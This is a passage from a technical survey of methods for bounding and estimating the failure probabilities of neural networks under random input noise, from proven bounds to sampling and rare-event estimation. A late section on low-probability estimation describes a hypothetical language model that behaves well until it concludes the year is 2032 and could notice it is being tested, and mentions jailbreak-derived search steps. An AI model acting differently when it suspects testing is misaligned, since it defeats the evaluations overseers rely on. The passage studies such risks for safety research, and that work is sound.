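At a noise level of 0.5, the example network fails in 18.4% of draws, but moment matching estimates 16.6%. This small error makes the network look safer than it is, and there is no sign of it in the calculation. A proven upper bound can't underestimate the failure probability as long as the assumed input distribution is right. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, want such proofs for critical applications like medicine and autonomous flight, and prefer them even to estimates with a confidence level.

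### Bounds from the steepest slope

The Gaussian Poincaré inequality limits how widely an output can spread. For independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every input,

$$\mathrm{Var}(f(X)) \;\le\; \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(X)\|_2^2 \;\le\; \sigma^2 L^2,$$

where $L$, the Lipschitz constant, is the length of the steepest gradient anywhere. The example network has gradient $(2,1)$ where both hidden units are on, $(1,0)$ or $(1,1)$ where only one is on, and zero where both are off. Therefore $L^2 = 5$, and the variance is at most $0.25 \times 5 = 1.25$. Its exact value is 1.128. The middle expression gives a tighter bound of 1.16, but to compute it one has to know how often each combination of units is on.

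Linearisation also gave 1.25, because the nominal input happens to lie where the network is steepest. At $(-1, 0)$, linearisation wrongly gives a variance of zero. The Poincaré bound there is still 1.25, which is valid but far above the actual variance.

For a function of one Gaussian variable, the inequality follows from the series that Wright and colleagues use for covariances. Setting the correlation to 1 gives the variance as $\sum_{k \ge 1} d_k^2/k!$. The same expansion applied to the derivative gives $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[f'(X)^2] = \sum_{k \ge 1} k\, d_k^2/k!$. The second sum multiplies each term of the first by $k$, so it is at least as large, and the two are equal only when $f$ is linear.

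Two further inequalities turn a spread into a bound on the failure probability. The first is a concentration inequality for Lipschitz functions of Gaussian noise. If the mean margin $\mu_m$ is positive,

$$P(m \le 0) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu_m^2}{2\sigma^2L^2}\right).$$

Cantelli's inequality instead uses the margin's variance $\sigma_m^2$ and holds for a margin with any distribution:

$$P(m \le 0) \le \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2}.$$

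The proof uses the quantity $(\mu_m - m + s)^2/(\mu_m + s)^2$, for any $s \ge 0$. This quantity is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever $m \le 0$. Its average, $(\sigma_m^2 + s^2)/(\mu_m + s)^2$, is therefore at least the failure probability, and this average is smallest when $s = \sigma_m^2/\mu_m$.

| Failure probability of the example network | Noise level 0.5 | Noise level 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
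| Concentration bound | 0.65 | 0.000045 |
| Cantelli's bound | 0.52 | 0.048 |
| True value | 0.184 | 0.000004 |

At the higher noise level, neither bound is low enough to show that the network is safe. At the lower level, the concentration bound overestimates the failure probability by a factor of about 12, and Cantelli's by about 12,000. Cantelli's inequality also covers distributions with much heavier tails than a Gaussian's, so it gives loose bounds on the probability of rare failures.

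Both bounds depend on the true mean, and Cantelli's also depends on the true variance. Since moment matching is exact only for networks with one hidden layer, putting its moments into Cantelli's formula for a deeper network gives an estimate rather than a guaranteed bound. For example, linearisation at $(-1, 0)$ gives a variance of zero, so Cantelli's formula would imply that noise never raises the margin above $-1$, although it does so in about 9% of draws.

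Proven bounds on the moments are enough, however, because overstating the variance or understating a positive mean only makes Cantelli's bound larger. The example's margin is a convex function, so its mean is at least its value at the nominal input, which is 1. Together with a variance of at most 1.25, this gives a proven bound of $1.25/2.25 \approx 0.56$. Most networks aren't convex, and in general the mean can differ from the nominal output by up to $\sigma L \sqrt{n}$ for $n$ inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the factor $\sqrt{n}$ alone is 55.

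The Lipschitz constant is also difficult to find in a deep network. The product of the weight matrices' largest stretching factors is an upper bound that is easy to compute. For the running example, it gives a variance bound of 1.31, only slightly worse than 1.25. For the altered network from the discussion of interval bounds, with margin $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 0.7$, the variance bound is again 1.31, far above the true variance of 0.222, because the product does not account for the cancellation between the two units.

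### Why an exact answer is out of reach in general

Computing the failure probability exactly would avoid loose bounds, but it is intractable for arbitrary networks because it can require counting the solutions of a logic formula. Suppose the formula is made of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and each of its $n$ variables is a network input that is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The hidden unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ equals 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's margin is the sum of one such unit per clause, minus $\tfrac12$. The margin is negative, meaning the network fails, exactly when every clause is true, so the failure probability is the number of solutions divided by $2^n$.

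An algorithm that computed this probability exactly would therefore count the solutions of any such formula. This is harder than deciding whether a solution exists, which is the 3-SAT problem. Complexity theorists call the class of such counting problems #P. Boetius and colleagues cite a proof by Marzari and colleagues that the problem is #P-complete for uniformly distributed inputs, so the general problem is at least as hard.

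The network in this construction has only one hidden layer, and the mean and variance of its output are easy to compute because any two clauses involve at most six variables. Computing the probability that the output falls in a particular region is hard when the answer must be precise or certain. Random sampling can estimate this probability to within a percentage point, with high confidence, in a number of runs that doesn't depend on the network, but it can't distinguish zero solutions from one solution among $2^{100}$ assignments.

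### Quadratic bounds

In 2019, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas published a method that extends the idea behind Cantelli's proof. Suppose that a quadratic function $q(x)$ is never negative and is at least 1 at every failing input. Then the failure probability is at most $\mathbb{E}[q(X)]$, which depends only on the input's mean and covariance, so the noise doesn't have to be Gaussian.

The difficult part is checking that $q$ is at least 1 at every failing input. The conditions $z \ge 0$, $z \ge y$ and $z(z - y) = 0$ describe a unit $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(y)$. The method replaces the products in such conditions with entries of a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. Optimising over such matrices is called semidefinite programming, and standard solvers can do it, although the matrix grows with the number of hidden units. The replacement allows some combinations of values that the real network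 can't produce, so the bound may be loose, but it remains valid.

For the example network, a suitable function is

$$q(x) = \left(\frac{3.25 - 2x_1 - x_2}{2.25}\right)^2,$$

which gives a bound of 0.56 at a noise level of 0.5. No smaller number would hold for every noise distribution with this mean and covariance. The gap between 0.56 and 0.184 is thus the price of not using the fact that the noise is Gaussian.

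### Linear bounds and splitting hidden units

PROVEN, which Lily Weng and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from the linear bound propagation that worst-case verifiers use. If $a^\top x + b$ is a lower bound on the margin, then

$$P(m(X) \le 0) \le P(a^\top X + b \le 0),$$

and the right-hand side involves only one linear function of the noise. For Gaussian noise it is a single value of $\Phi$.

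In the running example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(y) \ge y$ gives $m(x) \ge 2x_1 + x_2 - 1$ for every input. The failure probability is therefore at most $\Phi(-1/1.118) = 0.186$, close to the true value of 0.184. Linearisation gave the same number as an estimate, and for this network it is also a proven upper bound.

The altered network is harder to bound because its first hidden unit lowers the margin, so the method needs a line above that unit's ReLU. No line stays above ReLU everywhere, so the method must restrict the inputs to a bounded region. A cut-off at three standard deviations keeps $x_1$ between $-0.5$ and 2.5, where the line from $(-0.5, 0)$ to $(2.5, 2.5)$ is on or above ReLU. The resulting bound on the failure probability is 0.187, plus 0.005 for draws outside the region, compared with a true value of 0.059.

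Splitting the problem by whether a unit is on or off removes the error, as it does in worst-case verification. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, apply this to probabilities. In the altered network it works as follows:

1. If $x_1 < 0$, the first unit is off and the margin is at least 0.7, so no failure is possible.
2. If $x_1 \ge 0$, the first unit equals $x_1$, and the margin is at least $x_2 + 0.7$. Failures in this branch have a probability of at most $P(x_1 \ge 0,\, x_2 \le -0.7) = 0.079$.
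3. Splitting the second branch again by the sign of $x_1 + x_2$ makes the network exactly linear in each part, and the probabilities add up to the true 0.059.

The bound drops from 0.19 to 0.079 after one split and is exact after two. Such proofs can also bound the probability of failures too rare to find by sampling. At a noise level of 0.1, one split is enough to prove that the altered network fails with probability at most 1.3 in a trillion.

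A large network has too many units to split them all, so the order matters. Wang and Tsiotras always split the branch whose upper and lower bounds are furthest apart. In that branch, one version of their method splits units in the earliest layer first. The sign conditions of these units are then exactly linear in the input, and the split itself adds no error. The other version ranks units by how much a split is likely to improve the margin's bound, and skips units whose sign the linear bounds leave too uncertain. The first version was better on fully connected networks, but the second needed up to 100 times fewer splits on convolutional networks.

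In theory the method is sound (it never confirms a false statement) and always finishes for a ReLU network. But each branch requires the probability that a random input satisfies several linear conditions at once, which has no convenient formula in high dimensions. Wang and Tsiotras estimate these probabilities by sampling, so their experimental results hold with a stated confidence, above 99.99% in nearly all cases. They also truncate the noise, in their smallest tests to a ball containing 99.7% of it. A result for the untruncated Gaussian would have to allow for the missing 0.3%, which matters little when checking whether a network succeeds 95% of the time but is far larger than a failure probability of one in a million.

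### Cutting up the input space

Boetius and colleagues split the input space into boxes instead of splitting hidden units. Their algorithm uses linear bounds to check whether all inputs in a box are safe or all of them fail. The total probability of the failing boxes is a lower bound on the failure probability, and one minus the total probability of the safe boxes is an upper bound. The algorithm splits undecided boxes further, starting with the most probable.

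For the altered network at a noise level of 0.5, the first cut is at $x_1 = 0$. The left half contains 2.3% of the probability and is safe. The second cut, at $x_2 = 0$, separates out the quadrant where both inputs are positive, which contains another 48.9% and is also safe. The failure probability is therefore between 0 and 0.489, and further cuts narrow this range toward 0.059.

Boxes are convenient because the probability of a box under independent noise is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. For correlated Gaussian noise, one can write the input as $A\xi + \mu$ with independent $\xi$ and treat the multiplication by $A$ as an extra first layer. The bounds are guaranteed to hold except for rounding errors, which the implementation doesn't control. Boetius and colleagues also prove that the bounds converge if ties have probability zero and the algorithm eventually splits every input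 dimension. The splitting rule in their main experiments doesn't meet the second condition, but a variant that meets it performed similarly.

The method can also compare probabilities. For instance, it can prove that a hiring network's acceptance rate for a disadvantaged group is at least 80% of the rate for an advantaged group. It bounds each probability separately, then uses interval arithmetic to bound their ratio.

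Splitting boxes becomes impractical when a network has many inputs. Halving every edge of a box produces 32 boxes with five inputs, but $2^{784}$ with the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit image. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, try to place the cuts better. They use samples to locate the boundary between safe and failing inputs, then fit regression trees to those samples and divide the space along the trees' branches. The samples only guide the subdivision, so the method still computes a guaranteed range for the failure probability.

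Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, bound the whole cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that the output is below $y$ for every $y$. The failure probability is its value at $y = 0$ when the output is the margin. For a ReLU network the calculation has these steps:

1. Divide the input region into polytopes, which are regions with flat sides, so that each hidden unit is either on or off throughout each one. The network is then linear on every polytope.
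2. Keep only the part of each polytope where the output is at most $y$. This adds one more flat side.
3. Divide what is left into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three.
4. Integrate the input's density over each simplex. If the density is a polynomial there, an exact formula exists.
5. Add up the integrals, and repeat for other values of $y$.

Suppose each input in the running example has uniform noise of up to 1, so $x_1$ is between 0 and 2 and $x_2$ is between $-1$ and 1. The density is $\tfrac14$ everywhere on this square. The failing inputs form two triangles, one with corners $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ where the second unit is on, and one with corners $(0,0)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$ where it is off. Each triangle has area $\tfrac12$, so the failure probability is exactly $\tfrac14$.

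If the density is not a polynomial, Kofnov and colleagues enclose it between two simpler densities, and they treat smooth activation functions similarly. Where the function curves upwards, chords lie above it and tangents below it, and where it curves downwards the reverse is true. Joining these segments gives one ReLU network whose output is never below the original's and another whose output is never above it. Since a lower output is more likely to be at most $y$, the lower network gives the upper bound on the distribution function. The two bounds converge as the segments get shorter.

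The noise must have bounded support, so for Gaussian noise the guarantee covers only the region the user chooses. The number of polytopes is a more serious limit because it can grow like the layer width raised to the product of the number of inputs and the number of layers. The experiments had at most three noisy inputs, and the average gap between the bounds ranged from 0.00008 to 0.076.

Kofnov and colleagues also compared their bounds with estimates from 100 million random samples. On a network that predicts the progression of diabetes, an average of 7 of the 20 estimates fell outside the bounds. With that many samples, the standard error is at most 0.00005, while the bounds on this network were 0.013 apart on average, so estimates could fall outside mainly where the distribution function is almost flat and the bounds nearly touch. For most purposes the sampled curve would be more precise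 than the bounds, although it lacks their guarantee.

### Certificates from random samples

Sampling can also provide a guarantee, of a weaker kind. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, draw $N$ random inputs and find the smallest margin among them. If it isn't negative and

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + 1\right),$$

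they certify with confidence $1 - \delta$ that the failure probability is at most $\epsilon$. The formula comes from scenario optimisation, a technique that replaces a condition on a probability with the same condition on every sample. It works for any noise that one can sample and for any network, and $N$ doesn't depend on the network's size.

For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the formula requires 25,026 samples. A simpler argument shows that fewer than half as many are enough. If the failure probability were above $\epsilon$, the chance of seeing no failure in $N$ draws would be less than $(1-\epsilon)^N$, which falls below $10^{-5}$ at 11,508 draws. In both versions, the required number of samples grows only logarithmically in $1/\delta$ but in proportion to $1/\epsilon$. Certifying the altered network's failure probability, which is on the scale of trillionths, would take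 about nine trillion runs this way.

Anderson and Sojoudi compared their sampling-based certificate with PROVEN on networks that classify handwritten digits. They looked for the largest $\ell_\infty$ radius within which uniform noise causes a chosen wrong answer with probability at most $\epsilon$. On a ReLU network with four hidden layers of 1,024 units and $\epsilon = 0.001$, PROVEN certified a radius of 0.0129 and sampling certified 0.569, about 44 times as large. Allowing failures in half of all draws raised PROVEN's radius only from 0.01289 to 0.01293. The worst-case certificate for the same network was 0.0096. The linear bounds, which get looser as the region grows, therefore accounted for almost all of the limit on PROVEN's radius.

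The linear bounds are exact on linear classifiers, where the gap shrank to a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Hoeffding's inequality, which PROVEN uses for this kind of noise, is enough to explain a gap of about that size. The sampling certificate is also cautious. For $\epsilon = 0.25$ it requires about 100 draws with no failures, and at the certified radii the networks failed in only 0.1% to 0.3% of draws.

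Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) also find a region that contains the output with high probability in a companion paper, *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*. If the region has $p$ adjustable parameters, $p$ replaces the 1 in the sample formula. For an ellipse of fixed shape around a two-dimensional output, $p$ is 3, and 291 samples were enough to show with 99.999% confidence that the ellipse contains at least 90% of the outputs.

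A larger region can be better for proving safety than the smallest one. In one of the paper's examples, the second output is a ReLU, so it can't be negative, and any value above $-0.5$ is safe. The network is therefore always safe, but the smallest disc that covers the sampled outputs extends below $-0.5$ and fails to certify it. A larger disc, chosen with the safety limit in mind, stays above $-0.5$.

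### Network sizes and running times

The methods differ most in what they assume about the noise and in the size of network they can handle:

| Method | Noise | Guarantee | Largest networks tested | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite programming | Known mean and covariance | Absolute | One hidden layer in the original work | Out of memory or over 120 s on larger networks |
| PROVEN | Bounded, and either Gaussian or independent across inputs | Absolute | CIFAR-100 networks with 3,072 inputs | 0.17 s on a GPU |
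| Wang and Tsiotras | Bounded; Gaussian in tests | Absolute in theory, with stated confidence in tests | CIFAR-100 networks with 3,072 inputs | About 1 minute on average, with a limit of 120 s |
| Boetius and colleagues | Any for which one can compute the probability of a box | Absolute, apart from rounding | Six layers of 50 units with 5 inputs; one layer of 10,000 units | 21 s on average for the first; up to an hour or more on the hardest benchmark |
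| Kofnov and colleagues | Bounded, with a continuous density in pieces | Absolute | Layers of 32, 16 and 8 units | Not reported |
| Anderson and Sojoudi | Any that one can sample | With stated confidence | Four layers of 1,024 units | 535 s for $\epsilon = 0.001$, 1.5 s for $\epsilon = 0.25$ |

Wang and Tsiotras tested several of these methods on the same problems. They added Gaussian noise to an input and asked whether the network kept the right answer with probability at least 95%. On two sets of toy networks, 49 of the 60 statements were true. Their own method and that of Boetius and colleagues confirmed all 49, PROVEN confirmed 9, and semidefinite programming confirmed none. On larger problems, with a limit of 120 seconds each, the share that each method settled was:

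| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN | Boetius and colleagues | Wang and Tsiotras, better version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| Text classification | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| Handwritten digits, ten layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

As expected, boxes work better for a handful of inputs and splits on hidden units for images. PROVEN's figures come from a reimplementation because its code isn't public.

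For the larger networks, however, testing the network directly on random inputs would often have been much easier. Wang and Tsiotras estimate their branch probabilities by sampling, so their certificates, like those of Anderson and Sojoudi, hold only with a stated confidence. 180 random inputs without a failure are enough to show, with 99.99% confidence, that the network succeeds at least 95% of the time. This test takes a fraction of a second and doesn't require access to the weights. Splitting hidden units would have a clear advantage if the branch probabilities had proven bounds, or if the failures were too rare for sampling to find.

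## The sampling view and the problem of rare failures

Anyone who can run a network can estimate its failure probability $p$ without propagation formulas or proofs, by drawing $N$ noisy inputs, running them all and counting the failures. If $k$ of them fail, the Monte Carlo estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{se}(\hat{p}) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

For the example network at a noise level of 0.5, about 460 draws give a standard error of 0.018, as large as moment matching's error. With 10,000 draws, the standard error falls to 0.004.

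Sampling works on any network, including the transformers that moment matching can't yet handle, and with any noise that a computer can generate. The estimate is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions approaches $p$, whereas moment matching's answer stays at 0.166 however long the computer runs. The formula for the standard error doesn't include the number of inputs, so a million draws give the same standard error for two inputs as for the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, where cutting the input space into boxes is infeasible.

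Sampling converges slowly. The error falls as one over the square root of $N$, so each further decimal digit of accuracy takes 100 times as many runs. Spreading the inputs evenly instead of drawing them independently helps a little. Wu and colleagues measured a gain of 1 to 10 times on networks with random weights.

### When every run succeeds

At a noise level of 0.1, the example network fails about 3.9 times in a million. A test with 100,000 draws will find no failures about two times out of three. The estimated failure rate is then zero, and so is the standard error calculated from it, which makes the estimate look certain.

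An upper bound on the failure rate $p$ represents the evidence more accurately. As in the previous section's sampling certificates, the chance of $N$ clean runs is $(1-p)^N$, which is about $e^{-pN}$ when $p$ is small. This chance falls to 5% when $pN = \ln 20 \approx 3$, so after $N$ runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is about $3/N$. Ruling out a rate of one in a million at 95% confidence therefore takes about three million clean runs. If one run fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/N$, and the same test takes about 4.7 million runs in total.

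Measuring a small probability takes more samples than bounding it. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the usual rule that measuring a probability near $10^{-r}$ with an error of 10% takes $10^{r+2}$ samples. For the example network, that is about 26 million samples.

Whether this is too many runs depends on the network and on how rare the failures are. Han and colleagues' sampling baseline performs about 420 runs a second. At that speed, three million runs take two hours for a single image, which is bearable, but ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion takes 83 days.

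### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues break one rare event into a chain of common ones. For decreasing levels $L_1 > L_2 > \dots > L_K = 0$ of the margin, with no limit at the start ($L_0 = \infty$),

$$P(m \le 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(m \le L_k \mid m \le L_{k-1}).$$

Here is how the method works on the example network at a noise level of 0.1, with 1,000 samples:

1. Draw 1,000 noisy inputs and sort them by margin. The lowest tenth have margins below about 0.71, which becomes the first level.
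2. Discard the other 900, and copy the survivors at random until there are 1,000 inputs again.
3. Move each copy by a random walk. The Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts or rejects each small step so that the walk follows the noise distribution, and it rejects any step that takes the margin back above 0.71.
4. The lowest tenth of the moved inputs set the next level. Repeat until the level reaches zero.

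The levels are about 0.71, 0.48, 0.31, 0.17 and 0.05, and about 39% of the last set have a margin below zero. The estimate is therefore $0.1^5 \times 0.39$, or 3.9 in a million. With ten steps per copy, this takes about 51,000 runs. If the samples at each level were independent, the relative error would be about 22%, and plain sampling would need 5.5 million runs to match it. Each tenfold decrease in the failure probability adds one more level.

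Engineers also call the method subset simulation, as *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) explains. Webb and colleagues had to add a stopping rule because, on a network that cannot fail, the levels keep decreasing without ever reaching zero. The running estimate of the failure probability can only fall, so they stop once it drops below a chosen minimum and report zero. A reported zero does not prove that the network cannot fail, but any failing inputs the method finds are real, and developers can use them for training.

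*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) later turned splitting into a hypothesis test of whether the failure probability is below a critical level, with guarantees that hold for a finite number of samples. In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, Tit, Furon and Rousset object that earlier methods ignore the network's readily available gradients, and they build an estimator that uses them.

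Splitting keeps the samples with the lowest margins, so it can miss a failure region if the margin does not fall gradually towards it. Suppose the example network also failed inside a disc of radius 0.001 around $(1.1, 0.1)$, where the margin would otherwise be 1.3. At a noise level of 0.1, the disc would add about 18 failures per million, far more than the original 3.9. But the first 1,000 draws would probably miss the disc, and the method would then discard all the samples near it because their margins are high. Splitting would usually report 3.9 failures per million instead of the true 22. Plain sampling would find about 55 failures in the disc in three million runs.

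### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the inputs from a different distribution $q$, under which failures are common, and corrects for this with weights:

$$P_{X \sim p}(m(X) \le 0) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(X)}{q(X)}\,\mathbf{1}[m(X) \le 0]\right].$$

In the example, a good choice of $q$ is the same Gaussian noise centred on the nearest failing point, $(0.6, -0.2)$. About half of the draws then fail. A draw at the new centre has weight $e^{-10}$, or 0.000045, because the original noise has that fraction of $q$'s density there. About 500 draws are enough for a relative error of 10%, compared with 26 million for plain sampling.

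In this small network, the gradient was enough to locate the nearest failing point. Finding that point in a deep network requires a search, and an adversarial attack is a natural tool for it. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses attacks to place the sampling distribution. Tit and Furon acknowledge that their method depends on how well the attack works and that it can't handle inputs as large as ImageNet's.

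A network may also fail in many separate regions. If there were a second, equally likely failing region on the other side of the nominal input, draws centred on the first would almost never land in it, so the estimate would be half the true value and its standard error would be misleadingly small. The remedy is to centre some draws on every point where failure is locally most likely. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) tries this on a small digit classifier, with two layers of 20 units and Gaussian noise added to all 784 pixels, and finds a huge number of such points.

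Webb and colleagues reject importance sampling because it scales poorly with the number of inputs, which is true when $q$ is chosen carelessly. Keeping the centre but making the noise 10% wider on each of 784 pixels raises the average squared weight to about 160,000, so about 160,000 weighted draws are worth roughly one ordinary draw. With two inputs, the average squared weight is only 1.03. Shifting the centre instead avoids this problem because the spread of the weights then depends only on the length of the shift, although in high dimensions the harder part is knowing where to shift it.

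The same methods apply to rare events other than classification errors. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) includes the case of a network that has learned to recognise the conditions under which a system crashes. If the network has learned these conditions correctly, the probability that it predicts a crash approximates the probability of a real crash.

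### Failures that neither sampling nor search can find

Splitting and importance sampling both depend on finding failing inputs. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, worry about failures that nobody can find this way. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a language model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could feed it invented newspaper articles from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies and work out that it is being tested.

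*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives a cleaner example from cryptography, a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a 256-bit string that looks random. (This is Gabriel Wu, not Wilson Wu, the first author of the 2026 paper on random networks.) Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but treating the output as random immediately gives a sensible estimate of that hash's probability, $2^{-256}$.

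They give two reasons to care about such small probabilities. A deployed model may process far more inputs than anyone tested, and a change in the inputs, especially a deliberate one, can make a rare failure common.

The Alignment Research Center proposes estimating these probabilities from the structure of the network. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with probability one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has probability $10^{-18}$, and a rough estimate of the three factors takes about three million samples instead of $10^{18}$. Each condition would turn up only about once in its million samples, so a decent estimate would take perhaps 100 times more, which is still far fewer than $10^{18}$.

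This estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. Conditions that all indicate the year 2032 seem quite likely to occur together. The analysis therefore has to use the weights and the input distribution to show that the conditions are independent, which is much harder than multiplying three probabilities.

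Hilton suggests that, instead of writing one convincing article from 2032, testers could randomise the details they can't guess, such as the president's name, so that the model would treat a tiny fraction of the articles as genuine. An estimator might then detect that three neurons each respond to one detail and that the model misbehaves when all three are active. An audience member asked why the probability under such a distribution should be informative about a real adversary's inputs. Hilton replied that adversarial training has the same difficulty, because someone has to think of plausible situations there too, but he wasn't sure that this was a very good answer.

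### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton tested this idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each input was a string of 21 to 34 tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code. A harmless event stood in for failure: the model gave a chosen token the highest logit for the next position. They ran each model on $2^{32}$ inputs, about 4.3 billion, to find the true probabilities. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and allowed each method only $2^{16}$, or 65,536, model calls.

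Two of their methods use importance sampling. One uses gradients to adjust each token's probability independently of the other tokens. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, favouring those that raise the target's logit. Its steps are borrowed from a method for jailbreaking language models, which means finding prompts that get past their safety training.

The remaining two methods extrapolate from ordinary samples. Quadratic logit decomposition splits each activation just before the logits into two uncorrelated parts. It combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Sorting keeps the amount of computation nearly linear in the number of original samples. The simplest method fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, much as the Gaussian failure formula does for margins.

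Both versions of importance sampling beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the Gaussian fit. The version with independent tokens did better on smaller models, and the random walk did better on larger ones. The Gaussian fit barely beat the best constant guess, which is about what plain sampling achieves with this budget. This suggests that a mean and a variance are a poor basis for estimating tiny failure probabilities. Hilton explains that the Gaussian shape of the bulk of the logits didn't extend to the tails.

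This result depended on information that a real user wouldn't have. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero, for which the scoring rule is undefined, so Wu and Hilton adjusted all estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, drop this correction and use a score that stays finite at zero. On the same benchmark, they find that importance sampling frequently returns zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition never returns zero, but it overestimates the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

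Parulekar and Liu also apply multilevel splitting to the activations before the logits instead of to the text. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to these activations and split towards the region where the target token has the highest logit. This avoids searching through text, but it estimates the token's probability under the fitted distribution. The estimate can be far too low if the fit misses part of the tail, as it did for some tokens on strings of hexadecimal characters.

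The ranking of the methods depends on which errors count as worse. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, Wu and Hilton's score is

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1,$$

which charges 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and only 1.4 for one ten times too high. Under this kind of score, quadratic logit decomposition benefits from its overestimates and beats splitting. When both errors cost about the same, splitting is best on the one-layer and four-layer models and ties with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. Someone auditing for catastrophes may well prefer the method that errs on the high side.

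The benchmark is unreliable for the rarest tokens. A token with probability $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in $2^{32}$ runs, so its "true" value has an error of roughly 50%. Parulekar and Liu find that the advantage of splitting is concentrated among rare tokens, where this error is largest.

### Cumulant propagation

After these experiments, the center moved to the simpler problem of matching the accuracy of sampling with an algorithm that deduces its answer from the weights. *Competing with sampling* calls such an algorithm "mechanistic" and illustrates the term with a network that has $2^n$ possible inputs. A crude calculation puts the network's average output at zero. If 100 test inputs all give the output 1, sampling would estimate an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be $100/2^n$, because nothing found so far in the network's structure connects those inputs to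 the rest.

The group conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure, a mechanistic algorithm can always be at least as accurate as sampling for the same computing time. The explanation may be as long as the list of weights and need not make sense to a human. The conjecture is hard to test in full generality, partly because "mechanistic" has no formal definition.

Moment matching is an early example of such an algorithm. It follows means and covariances, which are the first- and second-order cumulants of a distribution. Cumulant propagation, the method of Wu and colleagues, continues to higher orders. The third-order cumulant of three units,

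$$\kappa[X_i, X_j, X_k] = \mathbb{E}\big[(X_i - \mu_i)(X_j - \mu_j)(X_k - \mu_k)\big],$$

measures skewness. It is zero for a Gaussian, as are all higher cumulants, so these numbers describe how far a distribution departs from Gaussian shape. The margin of the running example has a third cumulant of about 0.30 at a noise level of 0.5.

The user chooses a maximum order $K$, and the algorithm alternates between two steps, as moment matching does. An affine layer multiplies the cumulants by its weights, once for each index:

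$$\kappa[Y_i, Y_j, Y_k] = \sum_{a,b,c} W_{ia} W_{jb} W_{kc}\, \kappa[X_a, X_b, X_c].$$

This is exact. For the activation function, the algorithm uses a Hermite polynomial expansion that generalises Wright and colleagues' covariance series. The expansion expresses each cumulant after the activation as a sum of products of cumulants before it, and the algorithm drops the higher-order terms.

In a random network of large width $n$, the covariance between two different units is only about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Its higher powers shrink quickly as $n$ grows, so terms containing them can be dropped safely. But a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink. Wu and colleagues therefore treat cumulants with repeated units separately, and for odd $K$ they also track one summary number from the next order. When they removed these two corrections, the error no longer fell as the networks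 got wider.

With them, the mean squared error falls as $1/n^K$. The theorem compares the time needed to reach a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$:

| Method | Time for a network of width $n$ |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo sampling | $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Cumulant propagation, best version | $n/\varepsilon^2$ |

The best version is therefore faster by a factor of $n$, up to constants. It stores the largest table of cumulants in factorised form, which saves one factor of $n$. The proof assumes independent Gaussian weights, a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a squared error no larger than about $1/n^2$. ReLU is not a polynomial, so the evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments.

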